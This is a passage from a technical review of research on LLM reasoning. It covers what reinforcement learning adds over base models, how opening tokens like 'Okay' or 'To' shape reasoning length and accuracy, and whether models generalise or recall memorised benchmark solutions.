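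The results from later steps may reflect the small training set more than reinforcement learning in general. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the 2,000 training problems almost 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on the others.

The base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a subset of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

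With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the GSM8K questions that the base model rarely got right. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one of these responses had valid reasoning.

Distillation, or training on another model's solutions, gave a different result. A Qwen model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes traces written by other models, so its base model has already had some of the benefit of distillation. This may leave less for reinforcement learning to add.

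### Better sampling without training

If a trained model mostly concentrates on responses that are already probable under its base model, a suitable method of sampling from the base model should be able to do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing whole responses x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability of x and α = 4, which makes probable responses much more common.

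Lowering the temperature favors likely tokens one at a time, which can give a different result from favoring likely complete responses. In a hypothetical example, opening A has a probability of 0.4 and leads to one continuation, while opening B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two equally likely ones. The three complete responses then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Raising the openings' probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A a 16% chance. Doing the same to the complete responses gives A a 61% chance, because A leads to the most likely response.

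Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution by repeated revision. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position and rewrites the text from there. It then keeps the new version or the old one, with odds that depend on their probabilities. After ten such revisions it moves on to the next block. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

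| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO on MATH problems | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling scores within 4 points of reinforcement learning on mathematics and higher on programming, which was not part of the training. But it uses almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature alone produces 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gains on MATH-500.

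The method may not help a model that tends to start its responses badly. Wang and Zhou found that picking the most probable of ten branches favoured short, direct answers and did worse than greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already writes solutions of about 600 tokens, so it hardly has this problem.

### Steering the base model throughout the response

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained to reason. They used the trained models' internal activity to sort the sentences in their reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its hidden states.

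In the main experiment, the base model wrote the response while the trained model ran alongside it. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the program identified the type of reasoning in the trained model and added the matching vector to the base model. The result was scored by the share of the accuracy gap that this closed:

share recovered = (steered − base) / (trained − base)

Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% on MATH-500, and its trained version scored 95.8%. Steering raised the base model's score to 81.8%, closing 60% of the gap. Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, although it was applied to only 5% to 12% of tokens. For the four distilled models, the average was 11%. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones reduced accuracy below the base model's.

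Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches new ones. This fits the findings of Yue and colleagues, but the 76% needs qualification. The percentage is highest for easy problems and small models, and is between 49% and 60% for the 7B and 32B models on the two harder benchmarks. The trained model also supplies guidance throughout the response, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could reason equally well on its own. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could partly reflect a failure to find good vectors.

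The steering result supports the view that the base model has much of the necessary ability, but it does not show that the first two tokens are enough to bring that ability out, because the steering also acts on many tokens after the opening.

### Evidence from longer training

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training could take a model beyond what its base model can do, and Wang and colleagues say that training in several stages may add abilities that no cue brings out. Skills could plausibly build on each other, with practice on easier problems making harder ones learnable. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses will contain a correct one, so the problem provides almost no training signal. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to one in 20, 56% of groups will contain a correct response. *Curriculum Reinforcement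 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can take a model beyond its base.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training raised the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled model, by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Better openings are unlikely to explain these gains, because the model had already learned to write long reasoning traces, and cues made almost no difference to such models in tests by Wang and colleagues. But higher average scores don't show that the starting model could never solve the additional problems.

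*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short training mostly brings out existing ability and that sustained training can add modest improvements in reasoning. The paper examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 23.5% of them with one sample, 78% with eight and all 29 with 64. In another experiment, training seemed to have levelled off at an accuracy of 30.0%, but 2,000 further steps raised it to 40.8%.

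In the Olmo 3 results, the cue keeps a bad opening from holding the base model back. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model with the cue solves 56.6% of AIME 2024 and 44.2% of AIME 2025, while the RL-Zero version without it solves 68.6% and 57.1%. This lead of 12 to 13 points suggests that reinforcement learning improved more than the opening, although each figure has an uncertainty of about 8 points. The base model might also catch up with more attempts, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed many more than 16 to do so.

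## How the first token keeps its influence in models trained to reason

Adding "Okay" doesn't help chat models that already write long reasoning traces, but the first token can still matter in a model trained to reason. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared the shortest and longest traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrote on MATH-500. The 100 shortest averaged 263 tokens and began with words such as "To" and "First", while the 100 longest averaged about 24,400 tokens and began with "Okay" or "Alright".

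Easy problems could explain both the short traces and their opening words, so Lin and colleagues also forced every trace to begin with "To". Averaged over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, responses became 5.4 times shorter in the 7B model and 3.3 times shorter in a 32B one. The word therefore shortens the reasoning, but it also reduces accuracy, to 60% of its usual level in the 7B model and 68% in the 32B model.

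Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace the two styles to the training data. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on a mixture of DeepSeek-V3 solutions, which mostly go straight through a problem, and DeepSeek-R1 solutions, which include checking and backtracking. Nothing in the mixture indicates why a problem was solved in one style rather than the other, so the model has to select a style at the first token based on weak evidence.

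The distilled models often pick a poor first token. On sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (the answer is 12), they mostly answer without reasoning at length, and opening with "Okay" raises their accuracy by up to 60%. When asked to name a country's capital, they tend to reason at length, but they do better when the response opens with "To".

Nguyen and colleagues did not retrain the distilled models on other data, but they did a similar experiment with GSM8K solutions, half in ordinary language and half in Python code. When each training problem came with only one kind of solution, the model's probabilities increasingly favored one kind or the other for any given new problem, but they stayed balanced when every training problem came with both.

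### The same text after a different first word

One word could affect thousands of later tokens through the sentences that immediately follow it. "Okay" might lead to a chatty first sentence, which leads to a chatty second one, and by then the word itself no longer matters. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Beyond the Opening* on three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, two built on Qwen (1.5B and 7B) and one on Llama (8B).

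Together, "Okay", "Alright", "To" and "First" open at least 92% of the traces on every benchmark tested, and forcing each word on the same questions reproduces the difference in trace length.

Then they took traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", kept the first 200 tokens, and replaced only the first of them. The model continued from there. If the word works only through the text it leads to, the replacement should make no difference, because the other 199 tokens are the same. On 500 GSM8K questions, it made a large one:

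| Model | Tokens still to come: original | "To" | "First" | Accuracy: original | "To" | "First" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 | 88.6% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 | 94.8% | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 | 89.0% | 86.6% | 85.9% |

The text in between has some influence. As the first token, "To" shortens the rest of Qwen-1.5B's trace by 83% when only the next 49 tokens are kept, and by 71% when the next 199 are kept.

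Edited traces read oddly, but the small losses of accuracy in the table suggest that the edit doesn't generally disrupt the model's reasoning. In one problem, a pet shop makes 50 cents on each goldfish and is 45% short of the $100 it needs for a tank. The edited trace begins awkwardly with "First, so I need to figure out", but the model goes on to divide $55 by $0.50, gets 110 fish and stops after 224 tokens. In the original trace, the model reaches the same answer but keeps rechecking it, using 659 tokens in all.

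The reverse replacement lengthens the reasoning. In Qwen-1.5B, changing "To" or "First" to "Okay" raises the remaining length from 48 tokens to 510, and accuracy goes from 74.1% to 75.4%. The increase in length is smaller in Llama-8B, from 47 to 235, and smallest in Qwen-7B, from 43 to 75. These figures come from unusual traces, because most GSM8K solutions that begin with "To" or "First" end before the 200th token. Only 165 of the 500 questions were left for Qwen-1.5B, and their solutions were nearly finished.

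MATH-500 gives a better view of the reverse replacement, since its solutions are longer. It also shows that the extra length can be worth having. In this comparison, the model keeps the first 50 tokens:

| Model | Begins with "To" or "First" | Same text, first word changed to "Okay" | Begins with "Okay" or "Alright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 66.5% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 75.8% | 86.4% | 88.3% |
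| Llama-8B | 58.6% | 78.1% | 81.7% |

Changing one word at the start of a partly written solution recovers most of the difference in accuracy and makes the remaining reasoning five to eight times longer. The first token therefore affects more than style, although on easy problems its effect is almost entirely stylistic.

The effect is weaker in programming. On HumanEval, with 200 tokens kept, changing a long-trace word to a short-trace one shortens the rest of the trace to 87–95% of its original length, and the opposite change makes it 1.2 to 1.6 times as long. On FOLIO, a set of logic puzzles, the figures are 58–85% and 1.7 to 3.0 times.

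### Which later tokens depend on the first

To find out where the first word acts, Liu and colleagues ran the model on two copies of the same text that differed only in their first token, for example "First" and "Okay", and compared its predictions at every position. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

J = ½ · D(p‖m) + ½ · D(q‖m), where m = ½ (p + q)

Here p and q are the two predicted distributions for the next token, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to compare the base and trained models. Swapping p and q does not change J. J is 0 when p and q are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.69.

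As an invented example, suppose the model has just reached an answer. The probability that it writes "Wait" next is 0.6 if its response began with "Okay" and 0.1 if it began with "First". If all other tokens are grouped together, J is about 0.15. For a token whose probabilities in the two cases are 0.90 and 0.88, J is only about 0.0005.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, the 10% of positions with the highest J account for 69% to 82% of total J. High values are more common near the start but occur throughout the trace. Some concentration would be expected with any edit, because most tokens in a mathematical solution are nearly certain given the text before them, so predictions can change in only a few places.

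Attention is the part of the model that lets each position draw on earlier tokens, giving each one a weight. Positions with high J tend to give the first token more weight than other positions do. Within a trace, the correlation between J and this weight is moderate, at 0.32 to 0.40, and falls only slightly after correcting for position.

Yang and colleagues had seen something similar in Qwen3-8B. When a trace opened with "Okay", later tokens attended to that word more than to any other part of the opening. In DASD-4B-Thinking, whose training traces begin with "We need", they attended most to "We" in the opening.

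### Blocking attention and swapping predictions

High attention to a token doesn't prove that the token has an effect, so Liu and colleagues intervened in two ways. One was to hide the first token in every layer, but only at positions where J exceeded a threshold of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. They did this by setting the token's attention score to minus infinity. The model converts attention scores to weights in the same way as it converts raw scores to token probabilities, so the first token's weight became zero and its share was divided among the other tokens.

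On GSM8K and MATH-500, this shrank the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" traces by 51% to 96%. It affected 1% to 23% of positions, depending on the model and the threshold. Hiding the first token at every third position affected more positions but shrank the difference less, so it matters which positions can attend to the word.

One GSM8K question asks for the age of a sister who, with her 12-year-old brother, made a combined age of 35 five years ago. Qwen-7B gets the right answer, 28, with either opening:

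| First word | Normal trace | First word hidden at sensitive positions |
|---|---|---|
| "First" | 125 tokens | 178 tokens |
| "Okay" | 1,030 tokens | 168 tokens |

Without blocking, the model solves the problem in the "Okay" trace and then checks the answer several times. With blocking, the two traces are almost the same, and both include the phrase "let me break this down step by step".

The intervention sometimes narrows the gap by lengthening short traces rather than shortening long ones. On FOLIO, Qwen-7B's "Okay" traces stay at about 900 tokens, while its "First" traces grow from 283 to about 680. The results are less clear on HumanEval, where hiding the word at every third position narrowed the gap more than the targeted version did in two of the three models. In Qwen-7B, one of those two, the difference was small. The gap fell from 1,175 tokens to 722, compared with 739 for the targeted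 version.

Some difference in length usually remains, which may be because blocking removes only the direct route. A position that can't attend to the first token can still attend to other positions that did.

The second intervention changes the model's predictions but not its attention. The trace keeps its first word, such as "First", but wherever J exceeds the threshold, the program draws the next token from the distribution the model would have had if the trace had started with "Okay". On the two mathematics benchmarks, this makes "First" traces 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. The opposite swap shortens "Okay" traces by 53% to 90%.

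This result is partly built into the method, because the program borrows predictions at the points where they differ most, which is bound to move the trace towards the other style. But no one could have known beforehand how few points would be enough. For Llama-8B on MATH-500, the strictest threshold selected 0.8% of positions. Many of these are presumably places where the model either finishes or starts another check, but Liu and colleagues changed them only as a group, so they can't say which ones mattered.

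Lin and colleagues had already shown that a model's reasoning style can change without changing the opening words. They compared hidden states from short and long traces of the same problems and extracted the main direction separating them. Adding this direction at every token shortened the reasoning, while subtracting it lengthened the reasoning and raised accuracy by up to about 1.5 points on average.

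### When the first step is wrong

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, also conclude that the beginning of a trace is unusually important, but the first step they study is much longer than a token. It is all the text before the model first writes "Alternatively". In their benchmark, this text averages 1,355 tokens, and it can contain definitions, equations and a provisional answer.

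One study sampled 64 reasoning traces for each of 60 AIME problems and dropped the problems that the model always or never solved. To judge a first step, it stopped the reasoning right after that step and made the model answer. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the final answer was right 40 percentage points less often when this early answer was wrong than when it was right.

That comparison has the same weakness as the first observations about "Okay". A hard problem makes both the early and the final answer more likely to be wrong. Liao and colleagues still found drops of 33 to 43 points after sorting the problems into three levels of difficulty. Sorting reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it, because problems within a level can still differ in difficulty.

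Their second experiment changes the text directly. They took a correct written solution, removed the sentences that announce the final answer, and gave it to the model as its own first step, followed by "Alternatively". In another version, they also changed the result by 1 or 10. For example, one solution correctly finds the fraction 100/13 and then has to add 100 and 13, but the altered version gives 103 instead of 113. With this kind of error, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for the 7B model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

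Liu and colleagues used the same 7B model, so the two small edits can stand side by side, although the problems are different:

| Edit | Accuracy | Tokens written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay" or "Alright" becomes "To" (GSM8K) | 94.8% → 93.7% | 1,019 → 483 |
| The result becomes wrong by 1 or 10 (AIME) | 94.8% → 28.5% | 946 → 1,120 |

Replacing "Okay" halves the length of the response but hardly affects the answer, because the word is compatible with any answer. Replacing the number with a wrong one has a large effect on the answer but adds fewer than 200 tokens to the average response. The wrong number, 103, is a claim about this problem, and the model will probably repeat it unless it redoes the addition. The small increase in length suggests that it rarely does. This is a hard test, because a finished solution gives the model little reason to look for a mistake.

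A first step with a more ordinary error does less damage. Liao and colleagues collected 53 competition problems, each with a flawed first step from which two distilled models had failed to recover. They tested eight open models on the problems with and without that step. Seven lost 3.7 to 11.4 points, which is only about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing and solved 47.2%. The models fail many of these problems even without the flawed step, which limits how far it can lower their scores.

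### From distilled models to base models

The distilled models reason whether the response starts with "Okay" or with "To" or "First". The first token mainly affects how long they reason and how much they check their work. Qwen-7B still solves about three quarters of MATH-500 after "To" or "First", and it does better after "Okay" because it works further on the same problem.

A base model may not begin a solution. After "Answer", Olmo-3-7B often writes a single line and stops, which leaves no long shared text on which to try a different first word. The experiments by Liu and colleagues therefore can't measure the part of a cue's benefit that comes from getting the model to start a solution.

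Liu and colleagues' findings are more relevant to the difference between Olmo-3-7B's short solutions after "To" and its long, self-checking ones after "Okay". This difference looks much the same in the distilled models. In both cases the model learned from a mixture of such texts, and attention could carry the first word's influence in Olmo-3-7B too. But Liu and colleagues studied only models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A base model might instead follow the style of its most recent sentences and make little further use of the first word. The random openings also showed that extra length alone doesn't help a base model.

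The closest evidence is an experiment in which Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" partway through Olmo-3-7B's responses. When inserted in the third paragraph or later, the word shifted the hidden states only briefly, so earlier text can outweigh its effect. In the distilled models, the word came first, followed by 199 tokens of contrary text, and it kept much of its effect.

The same replacement would be easy to run on Olmo-3-7B. An experimenter could change the "Okay" that begins a response to "To", keep the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. If the model still checked its work, the first word would matter only because of the text it leads the model to write. If the checking stopped, the base model would depend on the first word itself, as the distilled models do.

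## Generalisation or recall in the reasoning that follows

The first word of a response can decide whether a model writes out steps and how long it keeps checking them, but the data edits don't settle whether the model works out its solution or repeats one from its training.

The glasses problem that PaLM-2 Large solved on its tenth branch comes from GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, two years before Google released PaLM-2. The problem and its solution may therefore have been in the model's training data. The model could have recalled the answer ($64), recalled a procedure for alternating prices and applied it to these numbers, or combined steps that had never appeared together in its training data.

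Changing the problem separates these possibilities. Suppose that a glass costs $7, every second one costs 50% of that, and Kylar buys 20. Ten glasses at $7 and ten at $3.50 come to $105. Suppose further that the shop then takes 10% off the whole bill, which leaves $94.50. A model would be expected to answer as follows:

| Version of the problem | Remembers only the answer | Remembers the procedure | Combines steps in a new way |
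|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $64 | $64 | $64 |
| New values | $64 or another wrong total | $105 | $105 |
| New values and 10% off the bill | Wrong | Probably $105 | $94.50 |

Applying a known procedure to new values is a modest form of generalisation. Real results are also less clear-cut than those in the table. A model can know the procedure but make an arithmetic mistake, and a correct $94.50 is a new combination only if the training text never combined the two discounts. That is unlikely for shopping problems, and nobody outside Google can check it for PaLM-2.

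### Coin flips, liars and nested sums

Wang and Zhou ran a test close to this one, using artificial tasks. They generated 100 new examples at nearly every level of difficulty, so PaLM-2 Large can't have remembered the answers to most of them, although the task formats were already public. In the coin task, several people flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it still shows heads. In the web of lies task, each person says whether the previous one tells the truth, and the model must work out whether the last one does. The arithmetic problems vary in length and in how deeply their brackets are nested.

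| Task | Greedy decoding | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, 2 flips | 70% | 94% |
| Coin, 3 flips | 53% | 57% |
| Coin, 4 flips | 48% | 55% |
| Web of lies, 3 statements | 76% | 87% |
| Web of lies, 4 statements | 58% | 63% |
| Web of lies, 5 statements | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Arithmetic, depth 0, length 3 | 39% | 56% |
| Arithmetic, depth 0, length 4 | 19% | 42% |
| Arithmetic, depth 2, length 3 | 8% | 35% |
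| Arithmetic, depth 2, length 4 | 0% | 16% |
| Sports understanding | 58.8% | 58.0% |
| Object counting | 36.0% | 39.2% |

The model generated correct paths when a solution took one or two steps and began to struggle at three or more. Wang and Zhou conclude that correct paths become rarer as tasks get harder and more artificial. They also infer from the scores that these paths follow what is common in the training text. On the harder arithmetic problems, accuracy rose only when the program tried many first tokens, which suggests that correct paths exist but rank low.

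Small slips that add up over a longer problem can't account for the coin results. If the model got the coin's state wrong with the same probability e at every flip, its accuracy after n flips would be

(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

An accuracy of 94% after two flips implies an error rate e of about 3% per flip, which predicts 91% after three flips and 89% after four. With 100 examples, the measured 57% and 55% are hardly distinguishable from guessing. Wang and Zhou found paths that followed the coin flip by flip, but the model easily lost track of the coin's state.

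The arithmetic results are better evidence of generalisation. There are so many possible answers that guessing would almost never succeed, so an increase in accuracy from 0% to 16% on freshly generated problems means that the model calculated some of them. When it made mistakes, it tended to work from left to right, as if 2 + 3 × 4 were 20 rather than 14. It seems to have applied a familiar procedure for simple sums to problems where that procedure doesn't work.

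### Test problems in the training data

Most of the evidence on fixed openings comes from older public tests, especially MATH-500, whose solutions models may have memorised. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off the problems partway through and let models continue. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and the rest concerns whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7, whereas Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

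Given the first 60% of each problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in this share of cases:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, before the last two tests existed. The drop to zero on those tests makes skilful guessing an unlikely explanation for the other figures. Guessing matters more when the model sees 80% of a problem, because the remaining text is short and often predictable. All three models complete 4% to 5% of LiveMathBench problems in that setting.

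Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the same 60% fragments, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It may not have remembered all those answers, since a model that has restored the question can then try to solve it. The figures establish that the model saw the problems. Wu and colleagues suspect that it also saw many of the solutions, because its responses contain coherent worked steps.

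They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers, with 1 to 20 operations, which no model can have seen. Without a chat template, the Qwen2.5 models did best at three operations and worse as the expressions grew longer, much as PaLM-2 had. Reinforcement learning gave steady gains on these problems only when the rewards were correct, whereas on MATH-500 even random rewards had raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

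Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers, but their baselines suggest another possible explanation. Much of the rise on MATH-500 only brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without the chat template, so training may largely have undone the harm from the template's unfamiliar layout. Recall and layout could both contribute, and an experiment on MATH-500 alone can't easily separate their effects.

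The cue experiments have the same ambiguity, because the right opening could start a model reciting a memorised solution. Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3, whose base models gained a good deal from cues on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little, but it writes out solutions even without a cue, whether or not it has memorised them. The transfer of some cues to programming does not rule out recall either, because HumanEval has been public since 2021.

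### The same cues on an older and a newer contest

AIME 2025 is a better test. The contest took place in February 2025, and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. If cues mainly released remembered solutions, they should help much less on it than on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year longer. Wang and colleagues report results for both contests, which give these gains in percentage points:

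| Base model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.9 | 13.8 |

The average gain is 12.4 points on the older contest and 10.0 on the newer one. With 30 problems in each, that difference could easily be chance. It could also mean that recall contributes a little, though most of the gain remains on the newer contest.

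AIME 2025 was probably new to these models. Olmo 3's pretraining web pages stop at the end of 2024, before the contest, but its mid-training data includes problems and solutions written by other models, some possibly later. Alibaba published its report on Qwen3 in May 2025, which left about three months for the problems to get into the training data, and outsiders can't search that data. A new contest problem can also resemble an old one closely enough for a remembered method to solve it. The results are therefore evidence against the models having recalled answers, but they may still have recalled methods.

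### Documents that teach a procedure

Another approach is to ask which training documents a solution depends on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

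The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

I(d) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

θ is the model's weights. ∇L(d, θ) is the gradient of the training loss on document d, which determines how training on that document changes the weights. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, and ∇f(θ) measures how the model's loss on its response changes with the weights. Ruis and colleagues checked the method on a fine-tuned model. Retraining without the most influential documents lowered its accuracy more than retraining without the same number of randomly chosen documents.

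One study ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to each question. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model, both times in pieces spread over separate documents, and never for the larger. Absence from the sample does not fully explain this, because a search of a random subset found documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 sums, and those documents did not rank among the most influential.

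What did rank high were documents that show how to do such a calculation. For the slope questions, the top 100 included an explanation in code or mathematics for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. One was a JavaScript function that computes

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the other slope questions, even though their numbers differed. Factual questions mostly did not share helpful documents in this way. Some of the overlap between slope questions came from the layout of the steps rather than the method, but control questions that looked alike and needed no reasoning mostly did not share helpful documents either.

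The study's one serious gap is that it covered only 5 million documents, a small sample of the training data, and could have missed a few highly influential ones containing the exact solutions. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such easy arithmetic, particularly since the answers that did appear in the sample had little influence. They also ignored the fine-tuning data and used only tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time. They accept that a model can still retrieve solutions it has seen often enough.

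This is good evidence that models solve easy problems by applying a learned procedure to new values. The study doesn't test openings directly, because the models were told to think step by step. But its results make it plausible that an opening such as "We can calculate" leads a model to apply a procedure rather than recall a stored answer.

### Known steps in a new combination

The most sceptical results concern combinations of operations that are missing from the training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the other moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the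 intermediate string before the answer.

The models got 100% of complete solutions right on combinations from the training data, but only 0.01% on a new combination of the same two operations. For example, when the training data lacked only the double alphabet shift, the models got the first step right every time and almost always got the second one wrong. They treated the problem like the most similar one in the training data. Shifting APPLE by 13 places gives NCCYR, and shifting that by 13 places gives APPLE again, since the alphabet has 26 letters. A model that instead moves the first letter to the end in the second step writes CCYRN.

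The opposite failure also occurred. Models trained on only one order of the two operations, and tested on the other, wrote the wrong intermediate string and then the right answer every time. The final string is the same in either order, so the models could follow the steps they had learned and still answer correctly. A correct answer after written steps therefore doesn't guarantee that those steps were the ones specified in the problem.

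Zhao and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss R on test problems:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss, Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The bound is consistent with their view that reasoning gets worse as Δ grows, but doesn't prove it. For completely new combinations, Δ is 1 and the upper limit on the loss is more than 2B. Since no loss can exceed B, the bound holds whether a model generalises perfectly or fails.

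Another reason not to apply the 0.01% to large models is that training on three pairs of operations does little to teach a model that operations combine freely, because memorising the pairs works equally well. Large models are trained on thousands of procedures in many combinations. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their letter tasks, but fine-tuning on a few patterns may also teach a model to memorise them. They acknowledge that their artificial setting may miss much of natural language.

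Their models also recovered quickly, starting to generalise to the missing combination when only 0.015% of the fine-tuning examples came from it. So the models lacked very little, but choosing among the responses they already gave would probably not have supplied it. Changing the opening of a response can only bring out a combination that the model can continue.

### Frequent phrases inside a solution

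A solution can combine recall and calculation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* that a model can produce single tokens from memory even when its method is right. Their experiments used OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3 with public training data. In one response, the model has to count how often the fruit "pitanga" occurs in a list. It goes through the list item by item, then wrongly writes "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text.

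To measure this kind of influence, they take the 20 most probable candidates xᵢ for a token, and compare the model's probabilities with how often each candidate follows the same preceding words w in the training data:

s = ρ( P(xᵢ | context), count(w xᵢ) )

ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the "5" in the pitanga response, s is 0.81. Similar scores cover associations with words in the question (0.03 here) and with earlier parts of the response (0.24).

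Li and colleagues also gave the 13-billion-parameter model common and rare versions of four tasks. The rare versions used longer numbers, decimals, base two, longer lists or an unusual instruction:

| Task | Common, with steps | Rare, with steps | Common, answer only | Rare, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 82.0% | 25.6% | – | – |
| Calculations taken from them | 89.8% | 39.3% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
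| Counting items in a list | 43.1% | 19.2% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Capitalising book titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |

The large drops on the first two tasks look like a failure to apply known procedures to new values, but the rare versions are also harder. Many people who understand addition would struggle with a sum in base two.

Among the wrong tokens, the immediately preceding words were the strongest of the three influences in up to 67% of cases. If the three were equally influential, each would be strongest about a third of the time. The scores are also correlations, and a frequent continuation is often the correct one. The method is useful for finding suspicious tokens in a solution, but a high score doesn't show that the model would have done better if it had not favoured frequent continuations.

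Book titles are the exception. The model can reproduce well-known titles from memory, and it gets 87.5% right when it answers directly but only 26.7% when it writes out steps. When the task is to capitalise only the first letter of the last word, recalling the title doesn't help, and writing out steps works slightly better than answering directly. So whether an opening that starts written steps improves accuracy depends on whether the model can already reproduce the answer from memory.

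### Reasoning as a way to remember

In other cases, writing out steps helps a model recall facts. When Wang and Zhou asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year, the model first wrote "1964" in the successful branches, a year it hadn't used when it answered directly. The higher accuracy on such questions therefore reflects better recall as well as better reasoning.

The birth-year questions involve a second step, but Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps even when a question asks for a single fact. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as needing several steps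 did not benefit more than simple ones, though there were few multi-step questions.

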